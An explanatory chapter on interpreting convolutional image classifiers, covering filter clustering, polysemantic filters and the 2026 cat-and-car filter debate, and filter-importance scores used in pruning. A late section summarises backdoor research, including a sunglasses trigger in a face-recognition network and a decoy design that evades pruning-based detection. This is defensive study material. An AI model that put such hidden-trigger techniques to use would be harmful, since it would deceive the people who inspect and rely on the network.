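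None of this shows that the filters form natural groups, because k-means can greatly reduce the total squared distance even when the data has no gaps. For example, it splits the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 10 into 1–5 and 6–10, which cuts the total from 82.5 to 20, a reduction of 76%.

Modularity has the same problem despite its baseline. The baseline is what we would expect by chance for a grouping fixed in advance, but the algorithm searches a huge number of groupings for the best one. Even in a network of random links, the best grouping usually has a *Q* well above zero.

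For a fairer comparison, the investigator runs the whole procedure on data with no groups in it, made by shuffling each filter's activations among the images independently of the other filters. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each filter responds but destroys any relation between filters. The investigator clusters a hundred shuffled copies and checks whether the real data have a higher clustering score than nearly all of them.

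An untrained network with the same layers and random weights is a harder baseline. Its filters have learned nothing, but their responses are still related because they all receive the same photographs. For instance, two random filters whose weights each add up to a positive number will both tend to respond more to bright images. Groups that appear just as clearly in the untrained network are weak evidence of what training produced. Trying to name the untrained groups is also useful, because photographs that share a colour or a texture can seem to share a subject.

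To test whether a grouping depends on the particular probe images, the investigator clusters the filters again on held-out images and compares the two groupings. The Rand index is the share of filter pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. For example, the groupings {A, B}, {C, D} and {A, B}, {C}, {D} differ only on the pair C and D, so they match on five of the six pairs and the index is 0.83. When there are many small groups, most pairs are apart in both groupings, so the index is high even if the groupings are unrelated. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and rescaling so that perfect agreement is 1. For the same two groupings, it is 0.57.

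Running the clustering repeatedly from different starting points shows which parts of a grouping are stable. If two filters end up together in 95 runs out of 100, the investigator can treat them as a pair. A filter that keeps changing groups probably lies between those groups. Retraining the network from new random weights is a more demanding test. The new network has different filters, so the investigator has to compare what the groups respond to rather than which filters they contain.

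### From a group to a name

Once the groups are stable, the next step is to work out what each one responds to. CNNVis, an early tool from 2016 by Liu and colleagues, starts by choosing the filters nearest the centre of each group to represent it. For each of these filters, it finds the five image patches in a large collection that activate the filter most strongly. By default it shows the top patch, and draws it larger for filters that rate as more important on a measure the user chooses.

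A second view shows the class averages as a coloured grid, with a row for each filter and a column for each class. CNNVis puts filters with high cosine similarity in neighbouring rows, so that blocks of similar filters are visible. Finding the best order takes roughly twice as long with each added filter, so the program first splits large groups using Mark Newman's graph-clustering method. Lines between groups show the weights that connect them. CNNVis averages positive and negative weights separately because strong weights of opposite sign could cancel out in a single average.

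Liu and colleagues tested the program with deep learning specialists on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had ten convolutional layers and an error of 11.32%. One specialist examined how the network separates cars from trucks. The early layers had filters for parts that both vehicles share, such as wheels, and these filters cannot distinguish the two. He then checked whether the top patches in each group came from a single class. Groups with patches from several classes became rarer in higher layers, and in the last convolutional layer every group seemed to contain only one class.

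This finding supports the view that later filters are more specific to classes, but it is weaker evidence about the groups. CNNVis clusters filters by their class averages, so filters that mainly respond to trucks will be grouped together even if one detects wheels and another detects cabs. Naming the group "truck" would be correct but would hide this difference. The specialists judged purity by eye, and three of the six who helped design the program were also co-authors of the paper.

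Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that filters with similar activations have similar roles. An investigator cannot confirm this from the groups alone, but can test it by ablating whole groups. They also suggest that an overfitted network contains filters that learned the same feature, and some pruning methods keep only one filter per cluster for that reason.

A synthesized image can help where photographs are ambiguous. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, began with a photograph or random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase a filter's output, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Without further constraints, the result fills up with fine, meaningless patterns. One remedy is a penalty *R*(*x*) for unnatural images, with a constant λ that sets its strength:

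$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(\Phi(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

A typical penalty measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Dai also slightly blurred, shifted and rotated each adjustment before applying it. The quantity Φ can be the output of one filter or the summed outputs of several, so an investigator can make one image for a whole group. However, if the filters in the group detect different things, the image may blend those things into something that no filter in the group responds to by itself.

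Dai's experiments also show that the content of a synthesized image depends on the classes in the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs was 92.7% accurate, and images made to maximize its "dog" score filled with dog heads. In a network trained to tell planes from dogs, the same procedure produced whole dogs with bodies and legs. Dai's explanation is that cats and dogs have similar bodies, so the first network relied on heads, while almost any part of a dog distinguishes it from a plane.

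A few top images show most of what a late filter responds to, but only a small part of what an early filter does. In Dai's network, trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the images that most strongly activated early filters included cage bars, green backgrounds and slanted horizons. An early filter's activations over the whole dataset formed a bell-shaped curve, so its top images were only the end of a continuous range. Late filters responded to sailboats, horse heads or cats sitting in a similar position, and gave low values for nearly everything else.

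To group the classes, Dai averaged each class's feature maps and measured the distance between two classes as ½(1 − cos). The algorithm then repeatedly joined the closest two under a new parent, much as agglomerative clustering does with filters. A second algorithm arranged filters into a decision tree for each class, from features that many classes share down to features specific to one. For a photograph of a cat, Dai marked the path through the tree and displayed the images that most activate the filters along it, which shows both what each filter responds to and where it comes in the sequence.

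Both projects used the small images of CIFAR-10. NeuroCartography, which Park, Das and colleagues published in 2021, applied the approach to the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. It groups filters that detect the same concept, such as the faces of different dog breeds. In a separate step, it places filters near each other on a map if their concepts often occur together, such as a dog's face and a dog's tail. Separating these steps avoids a common error in clustering by activation, which can group two different things just because they appear in the same photographs. NeuroCartography also does not compare every pair of filters, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of filters rather than its square. Participants in a large human study found that its groups represented coherent concepts. NeurFlow, a later method, forms groups from the filters that matter most for a chosen class.

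### Filters with more than one subject

All four clustering algorithms put each filter in exactly one group, which is awkward for a polysemantic filter. The best-known example is a filter in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Suppose that 10 of 100 probe images show cats and 10 others show cars. One filter responds only to the cats, one only to the cars and one to both, always with the same strength. The mixed filter has a correlation of 0.67 with each of the other two, which have a correlation of −0.11 with each other. If the correlation cut-off is 0.7, agglomerative clustering leaves the mixed filter in a group of its own. If the cut-off is 0.6 and the algorithm measures the distance between groups by their closest pair, all three filters end up in one group. K-means with *K* = 2 puts the mixed filter with either the cat filter or the car filter, and the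 description of that group then omits half of the images the mixed filter responds to.

Soft clustering avoids forcing each filter into one group by giving it a degree of membership in every group, such as half in cats and half in cars. Another solution is to cluster the images that activate a single filter. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) uses this approach to measure how cleanly the images that most activate a filter separate into groups, compared with chance. It then changes patches of the images to test whether the groups cause the filter's activity.

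A third approach uses features from a sparse autoencoder, rather than filters, as the basic units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and split some polysemantic filters into cleaner features. An investigator could cluster these features instead of filters, but they belong to an approximation of the network.

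The argument for this approach depends on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. Superposition would explain polysemantic filters, but filters can also be polysemantic for other reasons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out.

Most naming methods look only at a filter's strongest activations, so they may miss a second subject. *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) also examines weaker activations. It builds on an earlier method that describes a filter with a logical formula, such as "cat OR car, AND NOT road". That method takes images in which people have labelled the objects, marks the regions where the filter is most active, and searches for the formula whose labelled regions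 overlap them best. The 2023 version first clusters the filter's activation values into several ranges, from low to high, and searches for a formula for each range. This might show that a filter responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars. The formulas can still use only the labels in the dataset, so if those cover objects but not shapes, no formula can include "pointed".

An image that activates a filter weakly may partly match the filter's main subject rather than show a second one. *Curve Detectors*, an article on a family of InceptionV1 filters, sorted images by how strongly they activate each filter. The weakly activating images tended to contain edges or angles, which partly match a curve. The article concludes that any unrelated function of these filters would have to be rare.

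### The dispute over the cat-and-car filter

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned the standard example of a polysemantic filter, the cat-and-car filter in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence from that network. Cammarata had also co-written *Zoom In*, the 2020 study that made the filter famous.

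He now believes that the filter detects a V shape. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the filter, 4e:55, also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The inhibition is visible only before the ReLU. In passages quoted on the blog thezvi, Cammarata reports more than a hundred such "generalized pose neurons" in InceptionV1, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

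Cammarata's broader explanation for filters that seem to mix subjects is that a filter starts with one subject during training and then extends to related ones, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the filters that were hardest to interpret, and found that they spread to related subjects rather than arbitrary ones. He also re-examined the circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition, where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog filters. Under that 2020 interpretation, later filters would recover the car from the combination, but he found that none of them did.

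Cammarata's most striking result is for the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable filters. After he improved the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's filters were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader filters, such as one for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. If this holds up, the number of polysemantic filters in a network depends heavily on its architecture, and counts from the original InceptionV1 do not carry over to other classifiers.

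Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was less convinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The objection has force because any collection of images has something in common under a broad enough description. "Pointed things" includes cats, cars, foxes, flames and pool tables. Someone who accepts that as one meaning will find far fewer polysemantic filters than someone who wants a meaning as narrow as "cat faces".

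Cammarata accepts that his percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but he thinks the exact number matters little and that why things share a neuron matters more. According to Head Topics, he says in his revision of 30 October that the filter still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The two sides are now closer on what the filter responds to, but they still differ on whether a shared shape makes cats and cars one subject.

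Nanda also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture of a neuron. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires with another neuron. Listing everything that activates a filter would not rule this out.

Two later papers address these questions in language models, so they bear on image classifiers only indirectly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) sorted each neuron's uses into modes, so a neuron can have one main use or several. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron has inputs that look unrelated,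 but it promotes the word "John" each time, whether for the password-cracking program John the Ripper or for the author of the fourth Gospel.

New images could directly test the V-shape explanation for the cat-and-car filter. If the shape alone drives the filter, a plain drawing of a V should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face with the same outline, and a cat with a round face should hardly activate it. If the V-shaped face produces a much stronger response than the drawing, the V shape is only part of what the filter responds to. If the explanation is right, the filter should also correlate most with filters for similar shapes on images of flames, pool tables and other pointed objects, even if clustering on ordinary photographs groups it with cat or car filters.

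## Scoring how much each filter matters

Clustering shows which filters respond alike but not which ones the classifier depends on, so researchers also give each filter an importance score. Some scores are computed from the filter's weights alone, while others require running the network thousands of times with different filters switched off. Each method relies on an assumption about what makes a filter important, and when that assumption is wrong, the method can rank a vital filter at the bottom.

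### Switching off one filter at a time

The most direct measure is the leave-one-out score, a version of Mozer and Smolensky's relevance that uses lost accuracy instead of added error. If *V*(*S*) is the accuracy with only the filters in the set *S* working, and *N* is the set of all filters, the score of filter *i* is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

To test this score on the four filters from the earlier example, suppose the network computes *s* = *A* + *B*/3 + 2*C* + 0*D* and answers "yes" when *s* is above 3. The right answer is "yes" for images 1 to 3 and "no" for image 4. The table gives *s* for each image after setting the listed filters to zero.

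| Filters removed | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 25 points |
| D | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 50 points |
| A and C | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 50 points |

Filters A, B and D all have a leave-one-out score of zero. Zero is the right score for D, because the output does not depend on it. But A and B contribute equal amounts to *s*, and either one is enough to keep images 1 and 3 above the threshold. An investigator who removed all three filters, expecting no loss, would see accuracy fall from 100% to 50%.

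One-at-a-time scores therefore miss filters that can substitute for each other, where the layer can lose either filter but not both. The greedy procedure of Abbasi-Asl and Yu avoids this mistake by recalculating the scores after each removal. Once A is removed, B's score rises from 0 to 50 points. The same problem arises with individual weights. Vadera and Ameen describe a pruning method from 2016, Dynamic Network Surgery, that marks weights as removed but restores any that become important after other weights are removed.

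*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) compared recalculation with an exhaustive search on the first layer of a small CIFAR-10 classifier. The layer has 16 filters, and the exhaustive search tried all 12,870 ways to remove eight of them. For small numbers of removed filters, the exhaustive search was not significantly better. That is encouraging, although a layer of 16 filters has far fewer possible backups than a layer of 512.

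The result also depends on what "off" means. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) replaces a filter's output with its mean over a set of validation images, so the next layer still receives its usual average input. In the example, replacing A and B with their means adds 3 to every image's score. Image 3 then stays above the threshold at 5, and the joint loss is 25 points instead of 50.

The main drawback of leave-one-out scores is that each filter requires a separate pass through the images. Scoring the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, on 25,000 images takes 430 million image classifications. Most other scores are meant to produce a similar ranking with less computation.

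### Weight size

The cheapest score needs no images at all. The L1 norm of a filter is the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

$$\lVert w_j \rVert_1 = \sum_k |w_{jk}|$$

For the edge filter with weights 1, 0, −1, the L1 norm is 2. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is 1.41. Li and colleagues chose the L1 norm for their pruning experiments because filters with small weights tend to produce weak feature maps. On VGG-16, removing a layer's smallest filters reduced accuracy less than removing random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they removed 90% of the filters. Accuracy dropped quickly when they removed the largest filters first. Weight size is therefore a useful sign of a filter's importance, at least for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

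Scoring filters by L1 norm implicitly assumes that the next layer gives all feature maps equal weight. Suppose filter B's weights and bias are three times filter A's. B's L1 norm and output are then three times A's, but if the next layer's weights on B's output are a third of its weights on A's, the two filters matter equally. Rescaling a filter and compensating in the next layer doesn't change what the network computes, because tripling a ReLU's input triples its output. The size of a filter's weights therefore partly reflects how training happened to divide the scale between one layer and the next.

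### Batch-normalization scale

Many classifiers have a batch-normalization step after each convolution, which puts every filter's output on a common scale. The network subtracts the output's mean μ over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad z_{\text{out}} = \gamma \hat z + \beta$$

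The importance score is the absolute value of γ. It takes almost no computation because γ is already one of the network's learned parameters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, point out that a scale would mean little without the normalization before it, because training could then shrink the scale and enlarge the filter's weights to compensate.

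Scoring filters by γ doesn't account for the next layer's weights, which can compensate for a small γ. The score also leaves out β. A filter with γ near zero outputs almost the same value for every image, but that value may not be zero, in which case deleting the filter shifts the input to the next layer.

The network-slimming method adds a penalty, λ∑|γ|, to the training objective, which pushes many of the scales towards zero and makes the scores easier to separate. Liu, Li and colleagues used this method to remove 70% of the channels of a VGG network, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.34% to 6.20% after fine-tuning. The penalty is a problem for explaining an existing classifier because training with a different objective produces a different network.

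### Activation size and share of zeros

Activation scores use probe images. The simplest is a filter's mean activation, which can be computed for all filters in a single pass through the images. *Adaptive Activation-based Structured Pruning* (2022) states the underlying assumption that if a filter's activation is small, the feature it detects is not important for the prediction.

Pruning filters in order of lowest mean activation can remove an important filter first. In the four-filter example, the means are 1.5 for A, 4.5 for B, 1 for C and 1.25 for D, so C would be removed first, even though it is the only filter whose removal alone reduces accuracy. D, which has no effect on the output, would be removed only after C.

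A related score counts how often a filter is silent. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, call it the average percentage of zeros. For *N* images and a feature map with *M* positions, it is

$$\mathrm{APoZ}_c = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{c,j}(k) = 0\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if filter *c* outputs zero at position *j* of image *k*, and 0 otherwise. Filters with a high percentage go first. If we treat each value in the example as a single position, D has 75% zeros and the others have 50%, so this score correctly selects D and then cannot separate the other three.

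Hu and colleagues ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found 631 neurons, including those in fully connected layers, that output zero more than 90% of the time. The average percentage of zero outputs rose from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last. They interpret high percentages as a sign of redundancy, reasoning that a neuron that usually outputs zero contributes little to later layers.

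Another interpretation is that late filters respond to rarer things. A filter that responds only to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes outputs zero on 99.9% of a balanced set of images, but the network may be unable to recognize that class without it. Hu and colleagues removed filters whose percentage of zero outputs was more than one standard deviation above the layer's average. Before retraining, trimming the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer reduced top-five accuracy only from 88.4% to 85.9%, while trimming the last six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers reduced it to 46.7%. Retraining restored accuracy in both cases, but the drop to 46.7% shows that the network had relied substantially on the removed filters as a group.

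Researchers disagree on whether activations are a better guide than weights to a filter's importance. Li and colleagues tried five activation scores on VGG-16, and the L1 norm of the weights did better than four of them. The fifth, based on how much the values vary within each feature map, matched or beat the L1 norm until 60% of a layer's filters had been removed, then did much worse in the early layers. *Adaptive Activation-based Structured Pruning* reaches the opposite conclusion on ResNet-56, where pruning by L1 norm could compress the network by at most 1.15 times without losing accuracy. The comparisons used different networks, and Li and colleagues also recorded activations before batch normalization and the ReLU, so their scores included values that the next layer never receives.

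### Estimating the loss from slopes

Training minimizes an error, or loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. Molchanov and colleagues define the importance of a weight *w*<sub>m</sub> as the squared change in the error *E* when that weight becomes zero, and estimate it from the slope of the error, *g*<sub>m</sub> = ∂*E*/∂*w*<sub>m</sub>:

$$I_m = \big(E(W) - E(W \mid w_m = 0)\big)^2 \approx (g_m w_m)^2$$

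This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which assumes the error keeps changing at its current slope. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes it as the most common way to measure the change in loss. To score a whole filter, the investigator can either add up the estimates for its weights, or attach one of Mozer and Smolensky's gates to its output and square the slope of the error with respect to the gate.

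The method adds little computation because ordinary training already computes the slopes for all the weights at once. It also estimates the effect of single removals accurately. On ResNet and DenseNet classifiers trained on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues found that its scores had a rank correlation of more than 93% with the effect of actually removing filters. However, that benchmark ranks filters by removing them one at a time, so even a perfect estimate of it would miss A and B.

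Squaring matters because removing some filters lowers the error, and a signed score would rank such a filter last even though it has a large effect on the network. The squaring has to come before averaging over many images, because positive and negative slopes nearly cancel at the end of training, leaving an average slope close to zero. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) therefore drops the first-order term and uses the next one, which depends on the curvature of the error. Computing curvature takes much more memory, and Molchanov and colleagues could not do it for their ImageNet networks.

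The straight-line assumption fails when the network is confident. Suppose the example network's error is max(0, 3 − *s*) on images that should be "yes" and max(0, *s* − 3) on the one that should be "no". All four images are on the correct side of 3, and far enough from it that the error stays at zero after a small change in any filter. Every slope is therefore zero, and so is every Taylor score, even though removing C raises the error on image 2 from 0 to 3. The errors used to train real classifiers are never completely flat, but they are nearly flat on images that the network classifies with high confidence.

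### Attribution scores

Attribution methods divide credit for one prediction among the parts of the network. Integrated gradients deals with flat slopes by measuring them along a path. It starts from a baseline, such as a black image, and averages the slope at many points on the straight line from there to the actual image. Applied to filters, with a baseline of zero activation, the score of filter *i* for an output or error *F* is

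$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

where *a* is the list of all the activations and α moves them from zero to their actual values. On image 2 of the example, the error falls from 3 to 0 along the path and C gets credit for all of it. On image 1, A and B get 1.5 each, and on image 3, the three filters get 1 each. The average credit over the four images is 0.63 for A and B, 1.00 for C and 0 for D.

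Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it, so that the total stays the same. In its simplest form, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. Image 1 has a score of 8, so A and B would receive 4 each.

Both methods rank the four filters sensibly. Relevance propagation takes one backward pass per image, and integrated gradients takes perhaps 50. Both assume that the network needs any filter that receives credit, but A and B receive equal credit and the network can do without either. The credit that integrated gradients assigns also depends on the baseline, which the investigator has to choose.

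Malik, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis*, pruned three types of network on four collections of medical images, using attribution scores computed from only ten images per class. When they removed the lowest-scoring 30% of neurons, average accuracy across networks and datasets fell by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points with relevance propagation and by 2.6 to 3.9 with integrated gradients. When they removed 50%, it fell by 20 to 26 points with both methods.

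They also varied how they chose the ten images: at random, by the network's confidence, or by clustering the images and taking some from each cluster. Malik and colleagues favour clustering, but with relevance propagation at 30% pruning, random selection did as well (1.6 points against 1.8). The standard deviations were around 4 points or more because the networks and datasets differ so much, so the averages don't show which selection method is best. The comparison includes only attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have beaten weight size.

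### Shapley values

The scores so far start from the complete network. Shapley values, which come from game theory, also take into account how a filter performs when other filters are missing. In a game, they divide a group's winnings among players according to what each adds to every possible team. Ghorbani and Zou treat filters as the players and accuracy as the winnings:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

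The difference in the numerator is the accuracy that filter *i* adds to the subset *S*. The denominator is the number of subsets the same size as *S*, so each size counts equally. Equivalently, one can switch the filters on one at a time, in every possible order, and average the accuracy that filter *i* adds.

With no filters, the example network always answers "no" and is right on one image in four. D never adds anything, so only the six possible orders of A, B and C matter. A adds 25 points of accuracy if it comes first or after B alone, 50 if it comes after C alone, and nothing if it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 20.8. B has the same value, C has 33.3 and D has 0. These values add up to 75 points, the difference between 25% accuracy with no filters and 100% with all four.

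This is the only way to divide up the accuracy that meets three conditions. A filter that never changes the result gets zero, two interchangeable filters get equal values, and a filter's values for two performance measures add up to its value for their sum. But a filter with a positive value may still be unnecessary. A and B each have a value of 20.8, yet removing just one of them doesn't change the network's accuracy.

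| Score | A | B | C | D | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1.25 | C |
| Share of zeros | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | D |
| First-order Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no ranking |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0 | D |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | A, B or D |
| Shapley value | 20.8 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | D |

The number of subsets doubles with every added filter, so nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a real classifier. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders in which to remove the filters and used two shortcuts. They stopped each order once the network had practically ceased to work, and counted the remaining filters' contributions as zero. They also kept a margin of error for each filter and took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. On a smaller network, the second shortcut reduced the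 number of samples about elevenfold. For Inception-v3, the whole calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this type of sampling.

Inception-v3 had an accuracy of 74% on ImageNet. Switching off the ten filters with the highest Shapley values reduced it to 38%, switching off the top 20 reduced it to 8%, and switching off the top 30 reduced it to chance level. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to neurons, about twice as many had to be switched off to reduce accuracy by the same amount. Many of the filters with the highest Shapley values were in early layers and responded to simple properties, such as white against black or vertical stripes.

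Switching off 20 random filters made no difference to accuracy, but switching off a random tenth of the network, about 1,700 filters, destroyed it. A random tenth would include about three of the top 30 filters, which accounts for some of the loss but probably not all of it. Most of the damage must come from filters that seem unimportant when only a few are switched off.

Training also affects how much a network relies on particular filters. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second network, SqueezeNet, to tell men from women in photographs, once normally and once with half the filters randomly switched off at each training step. The version trained with filters switched off relied less on particular ones and could lose almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, with little harm. It still failed when they removed the 30 highest-scoring filters.

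### How far the scores agree

When several scores select the same filters, their agreement may not be independent evidence about those filters. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, compared the rankings that different scores produce. They began with four scores based on weights: the L1 norm, the L2 norm and two that measure how far a filter's weights are from those of the other filters in its layer. The last two rest on a different idea, that a filter near the centre of the group is easy to replace. Yet in one layer of VGG-16, all four scores selected the same eight filters for removal. In most layers of the networks they tested, the rank correlations between the scores were above 0.9.

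They attribute the agreement to the weights in a trained layer having a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The centre of the group is therefore close to zero, so the distance from it is almost the same as the size of the weights. The agreement follows from arithmetic, so it isn't further evidence that the selected filters are unimportant.

Scores of different types agree much less. Huang and colleagues compared weight norms, Taylor estimates, batch-normalization parameters and activation scores, including the share of activations that are zero. In some layers, most pairs of scores had a rank correlation below 0.7, and a filter could be important by one score and redundant by another. Two versions of the Taylor estimate disagreed with each other in layers where one of them closely matched the weight norms.

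Even the L1 and L2 norms can give different orders when an investigator ranks the filters of all layers together. Suppose one layer's filters have 576 weights with a typical size of 0.03, and another's have 4,608 weights with a typical size of 0.01. The L1 norms are about 14 and 37, so the first layer's filters would be pruned first. The L2 norms are about 0.72 and 0.68, so the second layer's filters would be pruned first. In ResNet-56, ranking all layers together would remove most filters from the first stage simply because its norms are smaller. Huang and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores by layer or setting a minimum number of filters for each layer.

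Many scores are also too close together to justify a ranking. If the L2 norms in a layer are 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, there is little reason to remove the first filter rather than the third. In the bell-shaped model, when filters have 4,608 weights, the standard deviation of either norm is about 1% of its mean. Huang and colleagues removed random sets of filters with similar scores from VGG-16, fine-tuned the network and repeated this 20 times. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, varied by as much as 1.5 points. They take this as a sign that the scores do not measure importance well, although fine-tuning also involves chance, so accuracy would vary somewhat even if the same filters were removed each time.

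### Large weights and important weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether the size of an individual weight indicates its importance. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, not a filter. They set each weight to zero in turn and ranked the weights by how much accuracy fell. The top tenth by size and the top tenth by accuracy loss overlapped by slightly more than 25% at most, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

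A weight's size is therefore a weak guide to its importance, though the 25% overlap may slightly understate how good a guide it is. ResNet-18, one of the networks in the study, has about 11 million weights, and deleting one changes the answer on at most a handful of test images. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the damage ranking largely noise, and noise in either ranking lowers the overlap. They consider the result most reliable for LeNet-5, a much smaller network.

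In another experiment, they removed a tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. The networks recovered unless the tenth removed was the one containing the largest weights. When they divided that tenth into narrower bands, the two ResNets failed to recover only after losing a band around the top 0.1%. Removing the whole top tenth also takes away much of a network's capacity, so the failure to recover does not show that each of those weights is irreplaceable.

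None of this carries over directly to filters. Removing a filter deletes hundreds or thousands of weights, both large and small, and its L1 norm depends on all of them. A filter can be important even if none of its weights are in the top tenth. Molchanov and colleagues also found that, for filters, weight size predicted the effect of removal much less accurately than their slope-based estimate did.

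### Importance on which images?

Every score that uses probe images measures importance for those images only. Research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network, demonstrates this most clearly. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three such attacks. In one, a face-recognition network identified 97.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a person the attacker chose. The other two networks recognized spoken digits and traffic signs.

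To disable a backdoor, filters in the last convolutional layer were ranked by their mean activation on clean images, which did not contain the backdoor's trigger, and the least active were removed first. The first filters removed had been inactive on all images, so nothing changed. The next had been barely active on clean images but active when the trigger was present. Removing them disabled the backdoor and barely affected ordinary accuracy, which began to fall only when more filters were removed. Stopping when it had dropped by 4% reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

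This result is useful to defenders, but it also shows that pruning can mislead an investigator. The backdoor filters were among the least important in the layer by mean activation, yet they controlled what the network did whenever the trigger appeared. An investigator who pruned the filters with low mean activation and studied the rest would have removed the only evidence of the backdoor.

More sophisticated scores would not help. If a filter outputs zero on every clean image, switching it off changes nothing on those images, so its leave-one-out and Taylor scores are both zero. Fine-tuning on clean images has the same limitation, because it adjusts only the weights of filters that are active on some of those images. By itself, it reduced the attack's success rate on traffic signs only from 99% to 92%. Weight norms don't depend on images, so they avoid this problem, but a large norm doesn't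 show what input would activate a filter that is silent on clean images.

An investigator can't find backdoors by looking for quiet filters either. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also designed an attack that removes the quiet filters, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the quiet ones back as decoys. In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the filters in the layer were silent with or without the trigger, a pair of sunglasses, and the same small group of filters responded to both ordinary faces and the sunglasses. By the time pruning disabled this backdoor, accuracy on clean images had fallen below 23%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning did work, because clean images now activated the filters involved in the backdoor.

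The choice of performance measure can change the ranking as much as the choice of images. Ghorbani and Zou scored each filter in their SqueezeNet by its contribution to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by sex and skin colour, and some scores were negative. Switching off the filters with the lowest scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with little loss of accuracy on the original test images.

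Ghorbani and Zou also scored Inception-v3's filters on images with tiny changes designed to make the network choose a wrong class. The rank correlation between these scores and the ordinary ones was only 0.3. Switching off the 16 filters that contributed most to the attack reduced its success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. They could find these filters because they had made the altered images themselves, but an investigator who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such images.

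## Pruning in rounds and inspecting the filters that remain

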